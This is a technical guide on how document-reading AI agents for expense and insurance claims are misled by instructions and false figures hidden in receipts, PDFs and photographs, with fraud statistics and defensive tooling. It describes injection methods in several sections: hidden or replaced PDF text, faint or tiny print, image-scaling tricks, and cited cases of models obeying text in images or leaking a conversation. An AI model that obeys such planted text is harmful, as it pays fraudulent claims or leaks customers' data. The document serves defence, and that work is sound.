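# AI agents that process receipts and insurance claims: how text in scanned documents and photographs misleads them, and how to guard against it

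## How software reads a receipt or claim photograph, and how text can mislead it

Companies that reimburse expenses and insurers that settle claims work from pictures of receipts, invoices and dented cars. Many now give those pictures to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. A system built around such a model is a document agent if it can also act on what it reads, for example by approving a claim. The person asking for the money supplies the document and so controls every word in it. The text may contain instructions to the software or false statements, and the software may also misread truthful text.

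### From upload to payment

Suppose an employee takes a client to lunch and photographs the receipt. It lists three items at 18.50, 14.00 and 9.50, then a subtotal of 42.00, 8% tax of 3.36 and a total of 45.36. The employee uploads the picture through an app and types a short note on the purpose of the meal.

An upload may be a photograph, a PDF or an email attachment, and the file often holds more than a person sees on opening it. A PDF can contain a layer of text behind the visible page, and a photograph usually records when it was taken and the make of the phone. After the upload, the software converts the file by splitting a PDF into pages, turning sideways pictures upright and shrinking each picture to the size the next step accepts. That step receives a picture of each page, called a page image. Shrinking can damage small type, leaving a tax line only a few pixels high.

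The older way to read the page is to use OCR (optical character recognition), software that turns a picture of text into characters, and pass the transcript to a language model. The newer way is to give the page image directly to a vision-language model. Some systems do both. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (Koltsov, Vatolin and colleagues, 2026) describes a forgery detector whose final model receives the document image and the OCR output, which includes each word's position on the page and a confidence score. A later step can use a low score as a sign that a digit may have been hard to read.

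The model fills in fields for the merchant, date, items, tax and total from the transcript or the picture. Developers often specify in advance which fields every reply must contain. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, tried this on 3,000 synthetic workers' compensation claims, asking OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for three facts about each injury. The replies followed the format, but the wording inside the fields varied. The model produced 224 different entries for the injured body part and 175 for the cause, which a fixed set of rules then sorted into 8 and 13 categories. On 100 claims that the two researchers labelled by hand, the body part was in the right category 91% of the time and the cause 83%. A fixed format therefore ensures that the "total" field for the lunch receipt is filled in, but not that the value is 45.36. A free-text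 field, such as the merchant's name, can also pass a whole sentence written by the claimant to the next step.

The software then checks what it has read. Ramp's *Policy Agent*, a help page from a company that sells expense software, lists checks for missing, duplicate, illegible and questionable receipts, and for odd spending patterns. Other checks add up the figures or compare them with outside records. The system then approves the claim, refuses it or passes it to a person, and the payment system sends the money for approved claims. Some companies set an automatic payment limit, an amount below which the system pays without human review.

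A claim photograph goes through similar stages, with damage in the place of figures. Hogale, Pai and Ravi (2026), in *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment*, built a pipeline of seven steps for damaged cars:

1. A specialised image model marks the damaged areas.
2. Ordinary code, with no language model in it, measures those areas and estimates a cost.
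3. Ordinary code looks up what the policy covers.
4. A vision-language model writes the claim letter from the photograph, the marked areas and a summary of the damage.
5. The model writes a damage report from the same material.
6. The model assesses coverage, from text alone.
7. The model draws up an action plan, again from text alone.

By the sixth step the photograph has dropped out, so a mistake in the text that arrives there has no picture to contradict it.

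### Why a model can take evidence for an order

The company's instructions and the claimant's receipt reach the model as one sequence. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A picture passes through an encoder of its own but ends up in the same place. For two early open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write the arrangement roughly as

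output = decoder( embed(text) ‖ encode(image) )

where ‖ means that the two sets of vectors stand end to end. Everything after that point works on the combined sequence. The company's request to extract the total and the words at the foot of the receipt are by then the same kind of object, and nothing in the arithmetic marks one as a command and the other as material to examine.

Databases once had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the data to the database engine separately, so the engine never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because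 they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token from the text so far.

Developers try to separate the document from their instructions by wrapping it in markers, labeling it as untrusted, or warning the model not to obey anything inside it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such measures useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give one reason in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained classifiers on the internal states of several models to measure which speaker a model attributes text to. Text written in the style of a user's request registered as the user's even when it was labeled as tool output, and a claimant can write text on a receipt in that style.

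Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the problem into a theorem. Picture a detector that looks at one vector inside the model and must say whether it came from the trusted instructions or from the untrusted document. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest error rate any such detector can reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

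TV here is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is still wrong one time in twenty. The distributions certainly overlap at the input, because the word "approve" gets the same starting vector on a receipt as in the company's own instructions. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap in the deeper layers. They add that document text feeds into the same computation that produces the model's decisions, and that training can cover only finitely many of the endless ways to encode one message. From these premises, they prove that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect protection.

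The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and a defence that nearly always works is compatible with it. It also doesn't cover systems in which a separate policy engine, outside the model, authorises each action. This exception is useful to anyone building claims software, because an approval rule in ordinary code is such an engine, provided the model's output alone cannot trigger approval.

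### The first demonstrations with pictures

Security researchers use the term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, for text that tries to direct the software reading it. Such text in a submitted document is an embedded instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model retrieves or receives, without talking to the model. The May 2023 version of the paper includes a picture with instructions in it, to the researchers' knowledge the first visual example.

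Weeks later, on 14 July 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed a public product, Google's chatbot Bard, following instructions written in a picture. Google had just let Bard's users upload pictures. Rehberger had only asked Bard to describe the picture (Rehberger, 2023, *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard*).

Bagdasaryan and colleagues published a different method the same month. They adjusted the pixels of an image until the model produced words of their choosing, with no legible writing in the picture. Plain writing had failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT, though they expected it might work on models trained to read text in images. Unlike writing a sentence on a receipt, their method requires access to the model's internals, which a claimant seldom has.

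By October, Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, had collected three examples of text in pictures misleading GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts pictures. In one, the model followed text in the picture instead of the user's question. In another, it sent a summary of a private conversation to an outside server. The third used text too faint for a person to notice. Willison argued that language models have to be gullible because they are useful only if they follow instructions. A model that processes receipts must also be good at reading faded print, which makes it easier to mislead with text.

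Models have improved since. Ye and colleagues found that simple embedded commands mostly failed against the models they tested, but text made to look as if it came from a more trusted speaker still often succeeded. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, and notes that the problem extends to pictures, video and audio.

### One receipt, three failures

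Processing the lunch receipt can go wrong in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each may end in a wrong payment.

| Failure | Total on the receipt | Total the software records | Faithful to the page? | Do the figures add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded instruction: a line at the foot tells the software to approve the claim | 45.36 | 45.36 | Yes | Yes |
| False content: someone has altered the total | 145.36 | 145.36 | Yes | No |
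| Misreading: the total is genuine but smudged | 45.36 | 46.36 | No | No |

With the embedded instruction, every number is right. Perhaps the lunch breaks company policy, or there was no client. The added line is there to get the claim past the step that would have noticed, and neither better OCR nor a check on the sums does anything about it. Screening for such lines helps somewhat, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways. The stronger safeguard is to limit what follows if the model obeys: let the model fill in fields, and let something else decide. (An embedded instruction can also aim at the fields themselves, in which case the figures may stop adding up or stop matching the page.)

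A false figure can mislead software without instructing it to do anything. A model that ignored every embedded instruction and read every digit correctly would still report 145.36, because that is the total shown on the document. Koltsov and colleagues note more generally that a forger who alters a single digit can make an automated pipeline act on false information while leaving little visible trace. In this case the arithmetic exposes the forgery, since 42.00 and 3.36 add up to 45.36, but it would not if the forger had changed the other figures to match. The company would then need either a forensic examination of the picture or evidence from outside the document, such as the card transaction or the merchant's record.

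The smudged total involves no bad intent. Checking the arithmetic also reveals this error, but the remedy is to reread the page at higher resolution, ask for a clearer photograph or have a person look. Treating the mismatch as fraud would cast suspicion on an honest employee over a difference of one unit of currency.

The last two cases are easy to confuse in code because in both the total disagrees with the sum of its parts. If the software silently replaces the total with the computed sum, it corrects the misread 46.36, but it also changes the forged 145.36 to 45.36. It then pays the correct amount but discards the only sign that someone tampered with the receipt. A log that keeps both figures alongside the page image lets a reviewer see whether the software misread the total or someone forged it.

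Models make similar errors with photographs that contain no text. Hogale and colleagues found that a small vision-language model named the type of car damage correctly 87.3% of the time, but when asked where the damage was, it reported damage in reflections and missed long scratches. They then compared three ways of prompting a larger model to write damage reports, with 100 reports for each, and counted a report as wrong if it asserted damage that human-verified labels did not support. With the photograph alone, 78% of reports were wrong. Adding the areas marked by the specialised image model reduced this to 31%. With only the claimant's written description of the incident, the model invented the location of the damage, and 92% of reports were wrong. Nobody had written the descriptions to deceive the model, which relied on them because it had no other information.

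### Who may give orders

The company or insurer sets the task, and the claimant supplies evidence. The claimant has no right to direct the software, however polite or official the document's wording. This division is the trust boundary, and everything in the submitted file, including hidden text and metadata, falls on the claimant's side.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users, each with its own level of authority. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes a rule from the May 2024 version under which a model should assume that file attachments and multimodal data contain untrusted material, and should treat any instructions inside as information. This rule covers receipt photographs. It describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that its production models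 did not yet fully reflect the document.

The ranking fits claims work imperfectly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models names three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. In an insurer's chat window, the end user is the claimant. A claimant may reasonably choose the language of the conversation or correct a misspelt name, but a model trained to be helpful to users may also go along with a request to approve the claim. The insurer therefore has to state explicitly that users cannot decide the outcome of a claim, and enforce that limit outside the model.

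The software also cannot simply delete everything that sounds like an order, because genuine documents contain instructions too. An invoice includes a request to pay a certain account by a certain date, and a receipt may include a reminder to keep it for returns. The software should record these as facts about the document where they matter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the general difficulty that enforcement must first find the instructions inside the data and then decide whether to follow them.

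David C relays a simpler rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An employee may submit an expense but not approve it, so a model that has just read the employee's receipt may submit figures but not approve them.

### What deployed systems decide alone

Lemonade, an American insurer whose products include home, car and pet cover, runs a claims bot named AI Jim. According to *Form 10-K*, Lemonade's annual report for 2025, the bot took the first notice of a loss without human help 96% of the time, and the company had automated roughly 55% of claims. The 55% covers claims in general, so it doesn't show how many depended on a photograph or receipt. Some payments took as little as two seconds. The bot passes a claim to human experts if it "is not authorized to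 settle" the claim or identifies concerns. The report lists as a risk that Lemonade's algorithms may not work as expected and could overpay claims.

Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* describes an agent, running on OpenAI's models, that applies a company's written expense policy to every card transaction and reimbursement. Its inputs include the OCR text of the receipt, the employee's memo, the merchant's transaction data and recent spending history. It recommends approval or rejection, or human review when a case is unclear. Ramp reports that early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% with accuracy above 99%, but these vendor figures are weak evidence of how well the agent handles receipts designed to mislead it.

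The agent's settings determine what it may do alone. According to Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, a customer can let it automatically approve expenses below a chosen amount, such as $1,000, or only for certain departments, merchants or spending programmes. Automatic approval may already be on for new businesses that keep the default workflows. Human reviewers can override the agent at any time. According to the *Admin guide* from Airwallex, a competitor, its expense agent can act as an approver for expenses but not for bills.

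In Ramp's arrangement, the agent whose recommendation can release an expense also reads the claimant's text in the receipt and the memo, though this is not evidence that anyone has exploited it. For card purchases, the agent also has a transaction record that the employee did not write, which makes an altered total much easier to catch. Sending uncertain cases to a person should help with smudges, but less with a forged figure that is legible. Ramp also offers flags for duplicate and AI-generated receipts, but describes them as one input that does not override the policy evaluation, so a customer should find out whether a flag by itself stops an automatic approval. If the lunch was in dollars, the amount limit would not help, because the true, misread and forged totals are all well below $1,000.

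## Estimating the exposure: who sends manipulated documents and what they can gain

A company needs a rough estimate of how many people will try to mislead a document agent, and how much each could take, before it decides how much the agent may pay out without human approval. Most published figures on manipulated receipts and claim photographs come from firms that sell software to detect them. These firms see many documents, but they sell more when the problem looks large. British insurers and their trade association also publish figures, but these mostly cover all types of fraud.

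### Fake receipts among AppZen's customers

AppZen, which sells software that audits employees' expenses, detected 1,471 AI-generated receipts in the 12 months to 15 May 2026, according to E-Commerce Times' *AI-Generated Receipts Hit 71% of Expense Fraud Flags* (2026). In total, 745 employees at 174 companies used them to claim $148,143. That is about $101 a receipt, $199 an employee and $851 a company.

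The number of fakes per employee varied widely, and so did the amounts. About a third of these employees sent more than one fake, and if the rest sent one each, the repeat senders averaged nearly four. At a single Fortune 10 company (one of the ten largest in America by revenue), 142 employees in 22 countries sent 340 fakes, almost a quarter of the total. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* gives a median amount of about $32, which it attributes to the economist James Broughel. If that figure covers the same receipts, a few large ones pull the average up to $101. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* mentions one employee who sent 45 fakes worth about $2,200 in total, and another whose fakes came to $12,900.

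The number in the headlines is the AI-generated share of receipts already judged fake. Among the fakes that AppZen flagged, that share rose from zero in March 2025 to about 14% in September 2025 and 70.8% by mid-May 2026. The September figure comes from *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from ICAEW, a British accountants' professional body. Treasury News Network quotes AppZen's chief technology officer as saying that fakes remain "an extremely small percentage of all receipts". Converting the count of 1,471 into a rate would require the number of receipts AppZen checked, which is missing. Dividing the count by 70.8% doesn't give the total number of fakes either, because the count covers a year and the percentage describes the end of it.

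A rising share of AI fakes also doesn't show that fraud grew. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, notes that people used to rely on templates from dubious websites. If every AI fake replaced a template fake, the total stayed flat. If template fakes continued at their old rate and AI fakes were added to them, the total grew about 3.4 times (1 ÷ 0.292). The 70.8% share is consistent with both cases. The initial figure of zero also counts only what AppZen's software caught, and AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* describes its detection as still evolving and improving, so some of the rise may come from better detection.

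### Why small sums suit automatic payment

A dishonest employee who keeps each receipt below the automatic payment limit only has to get past the software. If the limit is $75, the employee could submit 45 receipts for $50 each without a person seeing any of them, while a single receipt for $2,250 would go to a person for review.

Companies leave small claims to software because checking every one by hand would cost far more than the fraud. Suppose a check takes ten minutes of a reviewer who costs $40 an hour, or almost $7. If one receipt in a thousand is fake, the company spends nearly $7,000 to catch one fake, and the median fake is worth $32. Anyone who submits expenses regularly can work out roughly the amount below which no person checks a claim.

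AppZen's chief technology officer says the fakes are "deliberately sized" to slip under most companies' limits. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* infers the same from the average amounts, roughly $100 for AI fakes and $182 for the older template kind. They may be right, but lunches and taxi rides are cheap anyway, and a person inventing a receipt has good reason to choose an ordinary amount. Both averages are also already well below the $1,000 limit that Ramp gives as an example, so the fakes would not need to be smaller to pass under it.

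If the limit explains the amounts, claims should bunch just below it. The Business Fraud Alliance, in advice relayed by ICAEW, treats repeated totals just under a limit as a red flag. A company can look for this bunching in its own reimbursement claims and compare them with purchases on company cards, where the employee cannot type in the amount afterwards.

### What employees admit to

Emburse, another seller of expense software, commissioned an online survey of 1,000 professionally employed adults in the US and 1,000 in the UK, carried out from 5 to 8 May 2026. In the US, 40% said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026) splits them into 19% who made up a purchase, 15% who raised the value of a real one and 6% who replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. The UK figure was 29% and the combined figure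 34%, according to Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026). (By coincidence, 34% is also what remains of the American 40% after subtracting the people with lost receipts.)

It isn't clear exactly what people admitted to. According to Emburse's American press release, the 19% completely fabricated a purchase, but according to its blog post, they received more money than they spent. For the UK, Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* uses the wider phrase "generate or manipulate" and gives the aim as topping up a salary.

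Some of the answers are hard to believe. Nearly one respondent in ten claimed to have built their own AI tool for making fake receipts. More Americans admitted to faking a receipt with AI than to passing off a personal purchase as a business one (27%), which is much easier, although the question about personal purchases covered only people who did so because of their finances. The stated margin of error of 3 points accounts for chance in who took part, but not for people who misread a question or clicked through it. The published results also don't show how often each person faked a receipt or whether the employer paid. The survey is decent evidence that a good many office workers have tried this, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

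The 27% also matter because examining the image of a receipt for a personal purchase would reveal nothing wrong. The receipt is genuine, the total is right, and the only false statement may be in the employee's note.

### Fraud against insurers

Insurers face fewer attempts per person, but for much larger sums. The Association of British Insurers, the industry's trade body, publishes yearly totals of detected fraud, and its *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion* covers 2024. For 2025, Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims* reports a 14% rise in value. *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* (Hughes, 2026) adds that the number of fraudulent claims fell, so the average fraudulent claim grew.

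The insurers Aviva, Zurich and Allianz UK have each published their own counts. Aviva's are in a press release (Aviva, 2026), Zurich's are reported in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026), and Allianz UK's are reported in *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026). The last column below divides value by the number of cases.

| Who detected it | Period | Cases | Value | Average |
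|---|---|---|---|---|
| British insurers together (ABI) | 2024 | 98,400 | £1.16bn | £11,800 |
| Aviva, including Direct Line | 2025 | 18,400 | £233m | £12,700 |
| Allianz UK | 2025 | 34,200 | £174m | £5,100 |
| Zurich | 12 months to autumn 2026 | 4,359 | £109.3m | £25,100 |

Allianz counts fraud in policy purchases as well as in claims, which may explain its lower average. All four rows cover only fraud that insurers detected. Verisk's *Connecting the dots* cites an estimate by the Association of British Insurers that a similar amount goes undetected, so a first guess at the total is twice the detected amount.

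None of the rows shows how much of the fraud involved a manipulated picture. Aviva reports "a growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but gives no count. It links the 39% rise in the value of its detected motor fraud to high-value attempts to inflate claims, and describes a shift towards exaggerated vehicle damage, repair costs, credit hire and injury. OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an international incident database, attributes the whole sum of more than £230 million to fakes made with AI, but Aviva's own release doesn't support that.

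Evidence from elsewhere is mostly opinion. Australian insurers say their defences haven't kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork, according to *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026). There is a little evidence in AppZen's expense data, where Australia ranks second in the world for the value of fabricated invoices but outside the top five for their number. The Australian fakes in that data are therefore relatively few and large, though the ranking also depends on where AppZen's customers have staff.

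The American data company Verisk, which sells fraud detection to insurers, surveyed consumers and insurers for *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* (2026). One in three consumers would consider digitally altering a claim image or document, and 76% of insurers say that manipulated submissions have become more sophisticated. In Generation Z, 55% said they were at least somewhat likely to make "a small, rule-bending edit", compared with 12% of baby boomers. People who would consider an edit may not submit one, but many seem to regard a retouched photograph as milder than fraud. In a survey by the British insurer Admiral, 27% did not realise that exaggerating a claim, or basing one on false information, is illegal.

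Aviva also reports that a small number of unscrupulous loss assessors, who make a business of handling policyholders' claims, inflate repair costs and the value of contents. Such an assessor handles many claims and can learn from each one what the insurer's software lets through, which a policyholder with a single claim cannot do.

### Embedded instructions are missing from the counts

Everything counted so far is either false content or a false claim supported by a genuine document. None of the individual cases above involves an embedded instruction, and none of the totals counts attacks with embedded instructions separately, so these figures don't show how common those attacks are.

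That gap could exist even if such attacks were succeeding. An embedded instruction that works produces an approved claim, possibly with every figure correct, and nobody has much reason to investigate a claim that looks fine. If an investigator later finds other evidence that the claim is false, the insurer will probably record it as ordinary fraud. A company could detect these attacks only by keeping the submitted files and searching them for text addressed to software.

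There is also reason to expect few attempts for now. A fake receipt for a $32 lunch may well succeed without any added instruction, and the sender would find it awkward to explain a line telling the software to approve the claim if a person read it. Adding instructions becomes more attractive where the software would otherwise refuse the claim, or where the agent can do more than approve claims.

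### Working out a company's own exposure

A company can estimate its exposure from the design of its own system, starting with a list of everything the agent reads and who controls each item. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, points out that many transactions, such as cheque deposits, expense claims and claims for damaged cars, now rely on a picture instead of the physical item.

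| Text the agent reads | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Receipt or photograph, including hidden text and metadata | The claimant |
| Expense note or description of the accident | The claimant |
| Repair estimate or supplier's invoice | The garage or supplier, and also the claimant if it arrives through them |
| Notes from earlier claims | The company's staff, but the notes may repeat claimants' words |
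| Card transaction record | The merchant and the card company |
| Expense policy or insurance terms | The company |

Each row also lists the worst action the agent could take after reading that text. An agent that only fills in fields can record a wrong total, and one that approves claims can release money up to its approval limit. If it can also change bank details or send email, it might redirect another customer's payment or leak their file, and the size of that loss doesn't depend on the amount on the receipt.

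For payments, the estimate is a multiplication:

expected loss = number of attempts × share that succeed × loss per success

The ceiling assumes a share of 1 and counts every attempt the system would allow. A company with 2,000 employees might automatically pay reimbursements of up to $75, with a limit of ten per employee each month. One employee with a reliable method could then take $75 × 10 × 12 = $9,000 a year, not far from the $12,900 in AppZen's worst case. If 50 employees used the method, the ceiling would be $450,000 a year. The same model reads everyone's receipts, so a trick that works for one employee will probably work for others.

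The expected loss is much harder to estimate. AppZen's average suggests $851 a year. If 34% of the 2,000 employees (the American share in Emburse's survey, excluding lost receipts) each took AppZen's average of $199 a year, the loss would be about $135,000, or 159 times as much. The low figure leaves out every fake that AppZen missed, and the high one assumes that employees who have ever cheated do so every year.

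An audit narrows the range. Suppose reviewers check 500 randomly chosen automatic payments against merchants' records and find no fakes. The true rate is then below about 3 in 500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If the company pays 60,000 such claims a year, at most about 360 are fake, and at the $75 limit they would cost no more than about $27,000.

When the company estimates the number of attempts, it should count every submission, including rejected ones, because people can retry. An employee who is asked for a clearer copy of a receipt can alter the receipt and send it again, and AppZen reports catching receipts that the same employee had modified and resubmitted several times. If each version independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 versions does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

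For an insurer, the number of attempts depends mainly on how many policies one person can get. With an automatic payment limit of £1,000 and two such claims a year on each policy, a single policy exposes the insurer to £2,000 a year and a ring with 30 policies to £60,000. Fraudsters try to obtain policies in bulk. Aviva stopped more than 105,000 fraudulent applications in 2025. A claim of the average size in the insurers' table, about £12,000, would exceed the limit and go to a person. The insurer can still lose the full amount through the agent's error if that person reads only the agent's summary.

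## Preparing the file and screening it for hidden text and instructions

The model receives a converted copy of the claimant's file, while human reviewers usually open the original in an ordinary viewer, so the two can read different things. An invoice may show a total of 45.36 on the reviewer's screen while the PDF's stored text has 145.36. A photograph may contain a sentence that the model reads but nobody would notice at normal size.

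### Two versions of one PDF page

A PDF stores each character as a code. A viewer displays the page by looking up each code's shape in the font and drawing it. Software extracts the text by looking up each code's letter in a separate table, usually without checking what the page looks like. This table lets people search and copy text, and the PDF standard doesn't require its letters to match the shapes.

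*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) catalogues 25 ways to make the extracted text differ from the visible page.

| Type | Methods | What a reviewer sees | What the software extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 11 | Nothing, because the text is white, transparent, minute, covered or off the page | The hidden text |
| Replaced text | 3 | An ordinary word or number | A different word or number |
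| Font decoding | 8 | Ordinary characters | Wrong or garbled characters, because the font lacks the information to identify them |
| Reading order | 3 | Columns in their normal order | The same words in another order |

Replaced text is especially hard to detect on an invoice, because the visible total looks normal and the file has no hidden passage for a filter to find. A changed reading order can attach a price to the wrong item. This also happens without tampering, since files often store columns and tables in a different order from the one on the page.

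Liu and Ming tried the methods on 16 PDF programs and on seven commercial AI services that accepted PDFs in March 2026. Nine of the 25 methods worked on Adobe Acrobat, the fewest for any program. Among the services, the number that worked ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. Of the 169 combinations of method, task and service that worked at least once, 161 worked in at least eight of ten tries. In 1,260 runs of the same documents without the trick, the planted text never appeared in an answer.

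The planted text in these tests stated false facts but gave no instructions. Sabr Research's *Stealth Content Injection in LLMs* (2026) shows the same effect on a small scale. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, added invisible text containing good news to a report on a business with flat revenue, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the business highly profitable. The model was still doing its assigned task, and the added text contained no instructions for a filter to detect.

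### Redrawing the page and checking the text layer

The simplest safeguard is to discard the text layer. Software renders each page as it would appear on screen and gives the model only that image or an OCR transcript of it, so the model never receives invisible text.

The company should do the redrawing itself, because if it sends PDFs straight to a vendor, it relies on a conversion step that it can't see. Gemini 3's web chat seemed to redraw short documents, and Liu and Ming found that none of their 25 methods worked on files of 1, 40 or 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked, and the user saw no sign that anything had changed. Results also varied with the route to the model. GPT-5.4 was open to 21 methods through OpenAI's own service but 17 through Microsoft's Azure.

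Redrawing also throws away the evidence that someone tampered with the file. To keep it, the company can store the original and compare its text layer with OCR of the visible page. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a tool that does this in four steps:

1. Search the text layer for passages that resemble known instructions to AI systems.
2. Crop the part of the page where each such passage should appear.
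3. Run OCR on the crop.
4. Report any suspicious words that are in the text layer but not in the crop.

The tool raised three false alarms, all caused by OCR errors, on 3,257 papers from a machine-learning conference. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that had them, including 65 CVs. Job applicants, like claimants, submit documents that software may judge, so the CVs are some evidence that people try to influence such software with hidden instructions. They don't show how often people do this, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching for phrases common in such instructions. Selecting documents this way also made the instructions easier for the tool to detect.

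Because PhantomLint starts by looking for instructions, it would miss a hidden second total. A claims system should compare the whole text layer with the visible page, or at least the total, date, payee and bank details. Many scanning apps put an invisible transcript behind the picture to make it searchable, so the system can't reject every file that contains invisible text. A difference between the layer and the page is the warning sign, but it doesn't prove tampering, because two OCR programs may read a smudged digit differently.

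PhantomLint's comparison took an average of 68 seconds for each conference paper on a 2021 laptop, though a one-page receipt should take much less. Liu and Ming's faster scanner inspects only the structure of the file and takes under 0.3 seconds. It flagged 0.48% of 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web for hidden text and 0.46% for replaced text. It also flagged 6.8% of academic papers for font problems, and all 30 of those that the researchers checked by hand were harmless. Such a scanner is good for choosing which files get the full comparison, but its warnings are a poor reason to refuse a claim.

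Metadata needs separate treatment. Redrawing a PDF removes its title and author fields, but a photograph may keep its metadata through every later step unless the software saves a copy without it. The original photograph's date and camera details may still help an investigator, but the model seldom needs them.

### CrackedPDFs: detecting hidden instructions before conversion

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, asked whether a detector could find hidden instructions in the PDF itself, before conversion destroys the evidence. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, including invoices and receipts, and made 29,322 PDFs from them, of which 9,774 contained hidden instructions and 19,548 were harmless. Each injected file in the test set had a harmless counterpart made from the same base document, so a detector couldn't score well just by recognising a template.

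The two researchers read the raw page contents and extracted text from the PDFs with the parsers pdfplumber and pypdf (or its predecessor PyPDF2). They also rendered the pages with PyMuPDF and ran OCR on them to confirm that the instruction was invisible. They then tested five detectors on 2,919 files not used in training. An F1 score combines the share of injected files a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1.0 is perfect.

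| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Meta's classifier, given only the extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression on the file's structure | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, a stronger learning method, on the file's structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid of structure and text | 0.960 |

PromptGuard found only a quarter of the injected files. The hybrid missed 2 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones (4%). Its published accuracy of 95.9% on matched pairs of injected and harmless files implies that nearly all 78 were among the 973 harmless files built to resemble injected ones. The false alarm rate was therefore about 8% on those files and close to zero on clean originals.

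A sixth detector, which weighed only the words in the extracted text, got a perfect score. An audit showed that it relied partly on marker words that the generator had put around every hidden instruction. If a vendor reports a perfect score, the buyer should ask where the test documents came from.

The hybrid detector did slightly worse than chance on instructions spelled out through an acrostic, a hiding style absent from its training. It ranked the injected file above its counterpart only 42% of the time. Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not test scans, pipelines that use only OCR, or attackers who adapt to the detector. A company that redraws every page doesn't need such a detector to keep invisible text from the model, but it could use one to identify who tried to hide text in a file.

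### Faint and tiny print

Redrawing keeps everything that is actually on the page, including very pale text. Murray found that the OCR program Tesseract could read text almost exactly as white as its background, so Murray had to blur low-contrast areas to bring the program's output closer to what a person would see.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well an attacker can hide text in a photograph before the model stops reading it. Bright, conspicuous text made GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, ignore the picture and give the attacker's answer in 73% to 100% of attempts, depending on the wording. When they shrank the text, none of 800 attempts worked at the smallest of five sizes, and 303 of 800 (38%) worked at the largest. Text slightly brighter than its surroundings worked up to 64% of the time, while text blended in pixel by pixel worked at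 most 10% of the time.

An attacker who makes the text harder to see therefore makes the attack less reliable. The exact rates may be higher than they would be in claims work, because the model received the photograph without a company task that could compete with the embedded instruction. The researchers also estimated visibility from pixel differences, which doesn't show whether a busy claims reviewer would notice the text.

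To check for hidden pale text, software can run OCR on the original image and again on a copy with stronger contrast. If whole sentences appear only in the second transcript, a reviewer should see the high-contrast copy. The same check works for tiny print if the software enlarges the image instead. Software shouldn't automatically erase pale print, because receipts on thermal paper fade and the text may be legitimate.

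### Words that appear when a picture shrinks

When software shrinks a picture, it calculates each new pixel from a group of original pixels, some weighted more heavily than others. An attacker who knows the method can alter the heavily weighted pixels so that words appear in the small copy but not in the full-size picture.

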